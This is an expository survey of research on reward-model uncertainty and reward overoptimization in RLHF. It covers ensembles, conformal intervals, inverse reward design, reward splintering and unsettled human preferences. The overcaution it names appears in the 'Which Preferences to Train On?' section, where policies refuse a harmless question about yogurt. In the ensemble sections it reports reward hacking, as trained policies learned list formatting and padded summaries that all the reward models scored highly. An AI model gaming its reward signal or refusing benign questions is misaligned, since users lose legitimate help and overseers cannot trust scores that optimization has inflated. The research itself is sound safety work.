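Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models in 2022, using language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each model in an ensemble on a random half of a dataset of people's choices between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. If disagreement between the models marks what they have yet to learn, labeling the pairs of summaries they disagree about most should improve them faster than labeling random pairs. The algorithm requested 4,096 labels, choosing each pair from 16 random ones. Choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing at random. Choosing the pairs with predicted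 probabilities nearest 0.5 didn't help either, perhaps because people disagree about many of those pairs.

To find the cause, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the data and used it in place of the annotators, so that they knew the true probability for every pair. They then compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, even though its disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They studied only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat.

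A year later, Coste and colleagues got much better results when they used ensembles to limit overoptimization. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and, in the main experiment, five proxies of 44 million parameters each. In one version they reversed a random 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, the ensembles finished as much as about 30% above the average single proxy with clean labels and as much as about 75% above it with noisy ones. They found no overoptimization when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized its variance, but they found some when they used the mean with noisy labels.

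Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty each reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. With either rule, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied where useful diversity among reward models comes from. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data similar to their training data, the models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet in best-of-16 selection, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses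 first more than half the time.

On Reddit summaries, policies using a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from different runs raised it to 90%. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Averaging performed at or near the top throughout, while taking the minimum score was generally worse than the alternatives.

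Even the diverse ensembles had errors in common. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were formatted as lists, both when the reward came from the whole ensemble and when it came from any one of three of its five members. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original posts. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization models for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

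Ensemble members may disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad because small differences in training matter there. Far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The two 2023 studies probably reached different conclusions partly because they measured quality differently. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same gold model provided the training labels and the final scores. If it favored lists or padding, these counted as real quality, so the experiments couldn't detect them as errors shared by the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels and, for some tests, used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels, as the judge. PaLM 2's ratings revealed more reward hacking than scores from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

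### Shared and separate errors

Afrin and Shihab give a mathematical account of why an ensemble can agree and be wrong. They consider J judges, which can be reward models or prompted language models, and write each judge's score for an answer as

score = q + b + e

Here q is the answer's true quality, b is the judge's constant for the prompt, and e is an error that varies from answer to answer. In the simplest case, e is the sum of a shared part c, the common-mode error, and an independent part u that is specific to the judge. Averaging the judges' scores leaves c untouched and reduces u:

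variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Adding c to every score moves the mean by the same amount and leaves the distances unchanged. If the judges have the same constant b,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose five judges each have an error variance of 1. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then Var(c) = ρ and Var(u) = 1 − ρ. The last column of the table gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the average of these five, which is 5/(1 + 4ρ).

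| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 triples the variance of the mean's error and halves the expected disagreement. A developer who watched only disagreement would conclude that the ensemble had become more reliable. Adding judges hardly helps at that correlation, because the mean of even infinitely many judges would have an error variance of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for five.

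Disagreement does carry some information. If the shared error stays the same and the judge-specific errors grow, disagreement and the mean's error both rise. But with five judges, averaging removes most of the growth, so the variance of the mean's error rises by only a quarter as much as disagreement. This is consistent with the weak correlation Gleave and Irving measured.

### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

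A developer might hope to estimate the shared error from some cleverer statistic of the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any quantity h that varies between answers and averages to zero. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and that every judge's error is e − h instead of e. Each score is then

(q + h) + b + (e − h) = q + b + e

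which is the same as before. Every mean, correlation and measure of disagreement calculated from the scores is therefore also the same.

For example, h could be positive for answers written as lists and negative for the rest. People might prefer lists, in which case the judges are right to score them higher, or they might not care about lists, in which case every judge overrates them. The scores are identical either way, so only evidence about what people prefer can distinguish the two cases.

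The proof applies only to evidence from scores. Its conclusion may not hold if we add assumptions about the structure of the errors or outside measures of quality, such as the two independent measures that Afrin and Shihab propose. The labels used to train the judges are also outside evidence, but only about the answers that annotators compared.

### How selection magnifies the remaining error

The bound of √(2v log K) on how much the winner of K answers is overrated also applies to an ensemble, with v as the variance of the mean's error. The proof is short. Let z₁ to z_K be the mean's errors on the K answers. For any positive number t, the largest of them is at most

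(1/t) × log(e^(t·z₁) + … + e^(t·z_K))

If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected value of each term inside the logarithm is at most e^(t²v/2). The expected value of the largest error is then at most (log K)/t + tv/2. Setting t = √(2 log K / v) minimizes this bound, giving √(2v log K).

A similar argument bounds the quality lost by choosing the top-scoring answer instead of the best one. The top-scoring answer can outscore the best one only if its error exceeds the best answer's error by at least the difference in quality. That difference is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors, and on average at most 2√(2v log K).

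With five uncorrelated judges, v is 0.2, and the first bound is 1.05 points for best-of-16 and 1.82 for best-of-4,096. With a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6, and the bound is 1.82 for best-of-16, because tripling the variance v has the same effect on the bound as cubing the number of answers.

These bounds were loose in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which used normally distributed errors. Across 120 combinations of judges, correlations and numbers of answers, the winner's overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the lost quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bigger risk is that the assumptions fail. A rare, very large error shared by all judges would violate the condition on the tails, and the judges' correlation wouldn't reveal it. The proof also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same tail condition given everything the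 search has found. Afrin and Shihab say it doesn't cover training in which this condition can fail as the policy changes.

They also audited real reward models and found that a panel of two DeBERTa models, one Gemma model and one Mistral model was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. They cite a similar result from Guneet Kohli, who found that nine frontier language models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different errors.

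In another audit, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The five-judge panel did on average 2.8 percentage points better than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Taking the minimum score, applying the variance penalty, or weighting judges based on their error correlations did not reliably beat the plain mean. The test had little power to distinguish these rules, because the answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time.

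### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction takes a different approach and sets the width of an interval from errors measured on held-out cases. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to reward models trained on numerical ratings. Ratings are necessary here because a comparison between two answers doesn't provide a number for an interval to contain. The method has four steps:

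1. A network predicts quantiles of the rating an answer would receive, for example the values that 0%, 5%, 10% and so on of ratings would fall below. For the 90% quantile, the training loss charges 0.9 per point when the real rating is above the prediction and 0.1 when it is below, so the best prediction has 90% of ratings below it. The median serves as the reward.
2. The developer takes a calibration set of rated answers that the network did not train on. For each one, the developer counts how many neighboring gaps between quantiles it takes to include the real rating, always using the narrowest block of a given number of gaps.
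3. The developer sorts these counts. For 90% coverage with 999 calibration answers, the chosen count is the 900th smallest, since 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900.
4. For a new answer, the interval is the narrowest block with that number of gaps.

Quantiles spaced 5% apart leave 20 gaps, and a perfect network would need about 18 of them for 90% coverage. If the network is overconfident, covering 90% of the calibration answers takes more gaps, so every interval widens. The number of gaps is the same for every answer, but their widths can vary from answer to answer.

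The guarantee requires the new answer to be exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning all orderings of the 1,000 cases are equally likely. The new answer's count is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the real rating whenever that rank is 900 or lower, which happens at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, because poor predictions lead to wider intervals.

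The 90% coverage is an average over all answers, so intervals can reach it by covering 94% of ratings on nine tenths of the prompts and 54% on the rest. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result, that coverage is close to 90% for nearly every individual answer, but it holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. The proof also requires that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones and that the ratings of each answer cluster around a single peak.

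Optimization undermines exchangeability because it selects answers by their scores. Suppose the developer calibrates 90% intervals on random answers from the policy and then uses best-of-N. Selection can multiply the 10% chance of falling outside the interval by as much as N. Coverage is still at least 60% for N = 4, but there is no guarantee for N = 10. Restoring the 90% guarantee for best-of-16 would require intervals that cover 99.4% of single answers, and at least 159 calibration answers. Best-of-4,096 would require more than 40,000 calibration answers, and the intervals would probably span most of the rating scale. Reinforcement learning has no N-fold limit on the increase in errors, since the policy can move to answers that were almost absent from the calibration set.

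The width of an interval also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. An interval has to contain a person's rating, so it must be wide wherever raters disagree, even if the network has learned their average well. And an answer unlike the training data can get a narrow interval if the network extrapolates to closely spaced quantiles for it.

Pan and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets of rated answers. For each method compared, they took the half of the test answers with the most certain predictions and measured how much of the variation in those answers' ratings the predictions explained.

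| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate (random half) | Ensemble | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 36% | 40% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 56% | 63% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 85% | 88% | 96% | 99% |

The estimates clearly help identify reliable scores among answers like those in the training data, although they only slightly outperform the best competing method. Pan and colleagues also report less reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments don't include policy training. They acknowledge that a severe shift during policy optimization could make the intervals unreliable.

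They do describe how training would use the intervals. A common reinforcement learning method draws several answers to a prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above the group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip, and a long, repetitive answer gets a score of 20 while a good one gets 8. The group's average is 9, so training would encourage the bad answer and discourage the good one. Their method multiplies each answer's contribution by

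S / (S + noise)

where S is the estimated variance of the true rewards in the group and the noise comes from the answer's squared interval width. With S = 4, an answer with a noise of 1 keeps 80% of its influence and an answer with a noise of 36 keeps 10%. This protects the policy only if the repetitive answer has a wide interval.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Running several large reward models during training takes a lot of memory, so researchers have looked for uncertainty estimates that need less. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one network three final layers and used the lowest of the three scores. Reinforcement learning with this method produced gold scores similar to those from an ensemble of three complete reward models. The method saves a lot of memory, but the similar scores also suggest that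 the three complete models added little diversity.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model with one final layer. That layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of features, which form a vector h. Their uncertainty for an answer is

b × √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h)

where b is a constant and M adds up the products hhᵀ for all the answers in the preference data, plus a small constant matrix. The formula is close to the Mahalanobis distance, but it uses the preference data instead of the starting policy's answers. If the data contain 100 answers along one direction of the feature space and only one along another, and all vectors have length 1, the uncertainty is about 0.1b in the first direction and 0.7b in the second. The proof that this limits the error assumes an infinitely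 wide network and leaves an extra constant that is the same for every answer.

In tests with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, this uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries. Part of the relationship may arise only because both the uncertainty and the gap grow during training. Miao and colleagues also had difficulty with the features of ordinary reward models, which suggests that the estimate may not transfer to every reward model.

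Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labelers compare the results. On summaries, policies trained with the uncertainty subtracted from each answer's reward won 50% of comparisons against ordinary reinforcement learning, lost 30% and tied the rest. A less pessimistic version, which uses the worst plausible reward function for the policy's answers as a whole, won 75% and lost 18%, but it also used good reference answers. Against ordinary training with the same references, it won 55% and lost 39%.

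*RewardUQ* compares several of these methods. It gives each score an upper and a lower limit and uses them to calculate limits on the preference probability. If one answer scores 2.0 ± 0.4 and another 0.5 ± 0.4, the gap is between 0.7 and 2.3, and the probability of preferring the first is between 0.67 and 0.91. The framework counts a prediction as confident when the two answers' score ranges don't overlap, and it tracks how often confident predictions are wrong. The size of the reward model and the network it started from mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model worked better than starting from a general-purpose language model, as most earlier studies did.

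### When the estimates are worth using

Uncertainty estimates cost little compared with human labels. With 4,096 features, Zhang and colleagues' formula takes about 17 million multiplications per answer, while a network with 7 billion parameters takes billions per token. Each estimate applies to a single answer, so a developer can lower one doubtful score without constraining the policy on every prompt, as a stronger KL penalty would. Errors specific to one judge do real damage, and averaging scores from several judges can reduce it even if nobody knows how large their shared errors are.

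The evidence that ensembles improve results is strongest under moderate optimization. Coste and colleagues' ensembles kept their advantage in best-of-N up to 8.4 nats, and Eisenstein and colleagues found clear gains for diverse ensembles when choosing among as many as 64 summaries. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the policies moved much further from their starting point. The larger reward model's scores eventually fell for policies trained with many of the single reward models and many of the ensembles that shared a pretraining run. Ensembles from different pretraining runs avoided this decline except when their members were the smallest models, but policies trained with them still learned to write lists and padded summaries.

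## When the training preferences do not settle the new case

An uncertainty estimate marks a score as doubtful but doesn't identify the cause. The reward model may be wrong about a new answer on which people have a clear preference. The training comparisons may fit several possible preferences that rank the answer differently. Or people may have no settled preference about it. More labels can help in the first two cases, but not in the third, because there is no settled preference for the score to match.

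### A clear preference and a wrong score

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, the policies refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while another harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them negative scores. The signs alone mean little, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores for a given prompt. But the policies learned to refuse, so the reward model used in training presumably scored refusing above answering.

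Few people would think a question about yogurt calls for a refusal. Here "valid" has its ordinary meaning, that the score agrees with people's choices within the tolerated error. A developer can check this by asking people, and a score that falls outside that error is wrong even if the reward model is confident.

### Several preferences that fit the same data

Two goals can produce the same behavior throughout training and different behavior afterward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that when training does not distinguish between two goals, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one. Reward models have the same problem. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gave one network ten final layers, trained them on the same preference data, and found that their scores differed by more than constant offsets.

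*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agent could take this ambiguity into account. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt and grass, so she tests the reward on maps of those terrains. The robot later comes across lava, and her reward, taken literally, gives it no reason to avoid it. The paper instead treats her reward as evidence about what she wants in the environments she had in mind.

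They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behavior in training, as judged by the true reward:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × average true reward of the resulting behavior in training)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the true reward for a route is 10 for reaching the target, minus 1 for each dirt cell, plus w for each lava cell. On the training map, Alice's reward sends the robot across five dirt cells. The true reward for that route is 10 − 5 + 0 × w = 5, whatever w is. The same holds for the routes that any other reward would have produced in training, since none of them could cross lava. Alice was therefore equally likely to write her reward if w is −10 or +10, and Bayes' theorem leaves the prior for w as it was. (This assumes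 a prior in which w is independent of the other weights.)

Now let the prior give equal probability to −10, 0 and +10. On a new map, the direct route crosses three dirt cells and two lava cells, and a detour crosses nine dirt cells.

| Route | w = −10 | w = 0 | w = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −13 | 7 | 27 | 7 | −13 |
| Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally sets w to 0 and drives through the lava. A robot that maximizes the average reward over the possible values of w also drives through it, because the average reward is the reward for the average weight. Knowing that w is uncertain changes the decision only if the planner is also averse to risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner compares routes by their worst case, so it takes the detour.

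In this situation, a score is valid if every reasonably probable preference that fits the data leads to about the same choice. Every value of w favors a nine-cell detour over a twelve-cell one, so that comparison is inside the domain of validity even though the map is new. The choice between lava and a detour is outside it. A reward model might still get that choice right, but only by luck, and held-out comparisons from the training maps would not show whether it had.

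### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but at test time one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. In both versions, the risk-averse planner entered lava less often than a robot that optimized the reward as given.

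The harder versions had no lava indicator, and each cell was represented by a list of 50 numbers. The planner still did well when the stated reward was a linear function of those numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier is likely to label at least one lava cell as the target, and the planner then can't detect that the terrain is new. The same problem would go undetected with a reward model whose features don't distinguish a new kind of answer from an old one.

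These tests are small and involve no human designers. The researchers picked the stated rewards at random or set them by hand, whereas real designers may make systematic mistakes that the formula doesn't allow for. The method also can't find a true reward that lies outside the set it considers. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would be close to what Alice wants.

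Another weakness of worst-case planning is that it depends on where the rewards have their zero. If the planner measures each route against the lava route, the lava route scores 0 for every w and the detour scores 14, −6 or −26. The planner then chooses the lava, because the detour's worst score is below 0. Taking the minimum over an ensemble of reward models causes a similar problem when the models' offsets differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the robot's starting position, and found substantial differences between them.

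The more basic objection is that such a planner also avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar cells contained gold, with w = +10, the direct route would be worth 27, but the planner would still take the detour, which is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using a giant pot of gold as their example, and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed such questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined them with cautious planning until the designer answers.

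Comparisons between answers can leave weights undetermined in the same way. If a score is a weighted sum of features, a feature that has the same value for both answers in every pair cancels out of the predicted choice, so the annotators' choices provide no evidence about its weight.

To prove that penalizing unfamiliar answers helps, Yu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the true reward doesn't depend on the directions in feature space that are missing from familiar answers. Lava and gold would then both have zero reward, and avoiding them would lose nothing. The prior in inverse reward design allows for gold with a positive reward, so a cautious agent can miss out on reward by avoiding it.

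### Reward splintering

Nobody has set the weight that Alice's robot gives to lava. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman have studied a related case, in which something people value turns out to consist of several features that used to occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because the other signs of death followed. Heart transplants broke that connection, so an AI police officer using the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of break model splintering, or value or reward splintering when a goal depends on the concept.

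*Reward splintering for AI design* illustrates the process with an AI that talks to people. After each conversation, the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction," and the click determines the reward. Suppose the AI starts to track whether people were in a good mood beforehand. This information helps it predict clicks but gives no reason to doubt what the reward is.

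Next, the AI starts to track smiles and finds that people in the training data smile almost exactly when they click "happy." The reward could now be for clicks, for smiles or for some mixture. As long as the two go together, a policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. But some people smile and leave without filling out the survey, and bored people click at random. Once the AI encounters such cases, the reward splinters, meaning that its possible definitions no longer agree.

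The essay proposes a way to detect this. For each candidate reward that fits the labeled data, calculate the highest value that any policy could achieve. Then take

average of these highest values − highest achievable value of the averaged reward

which is never negative. Suppose that helping people well gets a click 80% of the time and a smile 80% of the time, and that no available policy does better on either. The measure is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Later the AI discovers that pestering people always gets a click but gets a smile only 10% of the time, and that clowning always gets a smile but gets a click only 20% of the time. The highest values are now 1.0 and 1.0, but helping is still the best policy for the average of the two, at 0.8. The measure has risen to 0.2.

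The labels and candidate rewards do not change, so the rise comes entirely from what the AI has learned to do. Disagreement within an ensemble, by contrast, depends only on the scores for particular answers. Adding a constant to one reward does not change the measure, although the relative scales of the rewards still matter.

### Extending a value to the new case

Once a reward has splintered, Armstrong and Gorman want the AI to carry the value over to the new situation, which they call value extrapolation. The AI generates several candidate rewards, then either asks people which one they meant or acts on a cautious mixture of the candidates. One mixture adds the logarithms of the rewards, which ranks policies by the product of their rewards. Helping gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while clowning gets 0.2 and pestering gets 0.1.

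Daniel Filan challenges the idea of mixing hypotheses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview. In his example, a person's past behavior fits two hypotheses equally well. One is that they want a high bank balance, and the other is that they want a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Past that length, the two hypotheses imply opposite preferences, so no mixture can satisfy both. Armstrong replies that a preference for such a reversal should have left traces in the person's behavior, and that the AI should ignore it if there are none.

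That rule is sensible, but the data alone don't determine the candidates, because someone also has to judge which changes are relevant. Armstrong concedes that conservative mixing is a placeholder for a full method and that it doesn't work for directly opposed values. The lava example contains such a pair, with weights of −10 and +10, and the planner avoids the conflict only because a detour exists.

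*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests value extrapolation in a simple platform game. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. At test time, the coin could be anywhere. The algorithm explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and produced two candidate rewards that matched these two goals. Each agent was then tested on 50,000 levels.

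| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of the two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent barely beat random rightward moves, and sometimes it kept jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it. Averaging the candidates helped without any new information about the reward, and a single human choice between two pictures helped more. The paper's claim to have solved the problem is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, the algorithm is proprietary, and a reward model for open-ended text would need far more than two candidates. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that even the number of candidates reflects a human judgment about which features matter.

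Armstrong explains why the exploration also mattered, using images that show the same digit twice, one above the other. A classifier could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or any curve in either of them. Unlabeled images with two different digits show that the top and bottom digits can differ, which narrows the list of useful candidates. A developer may therefore need examples from the new setting, though not labels, to find the right candidates. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead relies on training in levels that distinguish the goals. It assumes the reward is reliable there, but acknowledges that reward functions may be wrong in just such cases.

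de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about extrapolation, because people value many things only for their effects. Nobody needs to watch a stranger run from a scorpion to know that the stranger doesn't want one in the bedroom. Suppose a person rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is then worth 6 points to that person, even if nobody has ever asked about it. A robot could fill in the weight for lava in the same way if it learned that lava destroys robots and that Alice wants to keep hers.

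This argument solves part of the problem that several preferences can fit the same data. Comparisons alone record what people preferred but not why, and the reason often determines what they would prefer in a new case. The argument doesn't help when two things that people value for their own sake, such as art and human lives, conflict. False beliefs are also a problem. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they think it is harmless, and leaves the question open.

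### When people have no settled preference

Inverse reward design and de Font-Reaulx's method are both ways to find a preference that exists before anyone asks about it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no such preference. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the assistant offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a response from someone with no opinion to report. An annotator also rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and then at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, one that people form on the spot. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what comes to mind.

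Wording also affects how people rate prompts. In a dataset of harm ratings, the same person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Inconsistent answers don't prove that a preference is missing. Hardly anyone is undecided about sabotaging reactors, so the annotator may not have understood the more technical wording. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but people can pay attention and still misunderstand. They classified only 44 repeated ratings from the first dataset, all selected because they differed by at least 15 points. They labeled 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, partly by judging whether the content gave people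 anything to have an opinion about.

The inconsistency also doesn't average out. More consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than less consistent ones, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on majority verdicts would therefore learn different verdicts depending on which annotators were in the sample. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent annotators would improve reward models.

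A person can also have stable, well-considered values and still be unable to rank two options. For example, someone might find neither of two condolence letters, one frank and one gentle, better than the other. Correcting a typo in the frank letter improves it, but the person may still not prefer it to the gentle one. If the two original letters had been equally good, the person should prefer the corrected one.

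No set of scores can represent this. If the original letters get equal scores, the corrected frank letter must outscore the gentle one. If they get different scores, the model ranks two letters that the person doesn't rank. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the general point that a single number can't represent incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that annotators have to choose one option and can't answer that the two are incomparable. As a result, the training data usually don't show the problem.

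In such cases, validity could mean that the reward model predicts what people would answer when forced to choose, but it can't mean agreement with the correct ranking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) accepts that enough good data could in principle train an AI to reproduce human responses to hard choices, but denies that those responses reveal people's values. Predicting forced choices is good enough for forecasting a survey but is a poor basis for optimization, because a policy could raise its score by learning which wording tips undecided people toward its answer. A stricter standard would require the reward model to mark the case as unsettled and leave the decision to someone else.

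### Values as useful regularities

Charlie Steiner goes further and doubts that people have exact preferences even about familiar things. Steiner's essay series *Reducing Goodhart* compares values to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law works well for thin gases but fails when the molecules are packed closely enough for their size and mutual attraction to matter. It is useful within its domain without being fundamental. Similarly, "She prefers two bananas to one" predicts much of what a person does without describing the brain exactly.

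Steiner calls a preference competent if it predicts a person's behavior across a wide range of contexts. If a person's answer about bananas depended on the order of the arguments they heard, saying they have a preference would explain little. Someone can have competent preferences about trivial things and still be confused about what matters most to them.

Outside the ideal gas law's domain, physicists can use a more accurate theory of molecules to find out how large the law's error is. Steiner thinks there is no exact theory of a person's values to use in the same way, and Steiner's position depends on this difference. *Goodhart*, the last essay in the series, argues that even complete knowledge of a brain would leave room for different conclusions about what its owner wants, because inferring preferences requires choosing a model of the person, and more than one model can be reasonable.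 The domain of validity is then the region in which the reasonable models broadly agree.

The reason for caution is different if preference models are only workable descriptions and none is the true one. Suppose ten models of a person's taste in food all fit their past meals. Nine of them rate a strange new dish 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an agent that maximizes the average would serve the dish. Steiner says averaging would be correct if exactly one model were true and each had a 10% chance of being the one. But if all ten are only workable descriptions, the high score doesn't mean there is a one-in-ten chance of a wonderful meal, only that the dish is outside the tenth model's domain.

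On this view, an AI can do harm without getting anyone's true values wrong. It can model people in a way they would object to, or settle conflicts between their values in a way they dislike. It can also push the world into a state where describing people as having preferences no longer works. For example, an AI might learn to change what people want as easily as it satisfies their wants. Asking people what they want would then reveal only what the AI had done to them. Steiner believes that where the models disagree, we would find a breakdown of preferences, which is bad in itself, rather than an indescribably good world.

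A commenter on the closing essay objects that an AI can't always stay within familiar situations. The future will differ from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technology, and sometimes every option will be out of distribution. This is a serious problem for any rule based on distance from past experience, since a strict version would forbid a cure for cancer.

The objection is weaker against a rule based on agreement between models of people's values. A new cancer drug may be chemically unlike anything in the past, but practically every reasonable model of what people want would rate it highly. The commenter agrees that options found by searching for extreme scores are especially dangerous, and the strange dish is one of those. The objection is just as strong for technologies that change people themselves, such as ways to edit memories or desires, because the models may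 disagree about every option, including doing nothing while others go ahead.

### Whether to extrapolate, stay away or ask

The disagreement about what an AI should do in a new case is partly about whether a true preference exists there.

| Position | What to do in a new case | Is there a true preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Avoid what the stated reward leaves open, and ask the designer | Yes, a reward function that the designer intends |
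| de Font-Reaulx | Infer the new value from known ones | Yes, the judgment the person would make on encountering the outcome |
| Armstrong | Extend the value, using human advice or a cautious mixture | No, but some extensions are acceptable and others aren't |
| Steiner | Favor options on which reasonable models of people agree | No, only models that describe people more or less well |

Marklund and colleagues, who use their theorems to argue for limiting an agent's capability, also assume that every outcome has a true reward. They recommend caution because a designer can't supply enough information about that reward. Steiner recommends caution even with unlimited information, because beyond some point there is nothing more to learn.

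Armstrong and Steiner agree more than the table suggests. Both reject the idea that human values have a hidden essence, and Steiner credits Armstrong with many of the same ideas. Armstrong is more willing to extend a value to new situations. One example in the AXRP interview is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which departed from what the writers intended but followed fairly directly from the phrase. A concept can also have more than one legitimate successor, as "hot" now does in physics and in the study of sensation.

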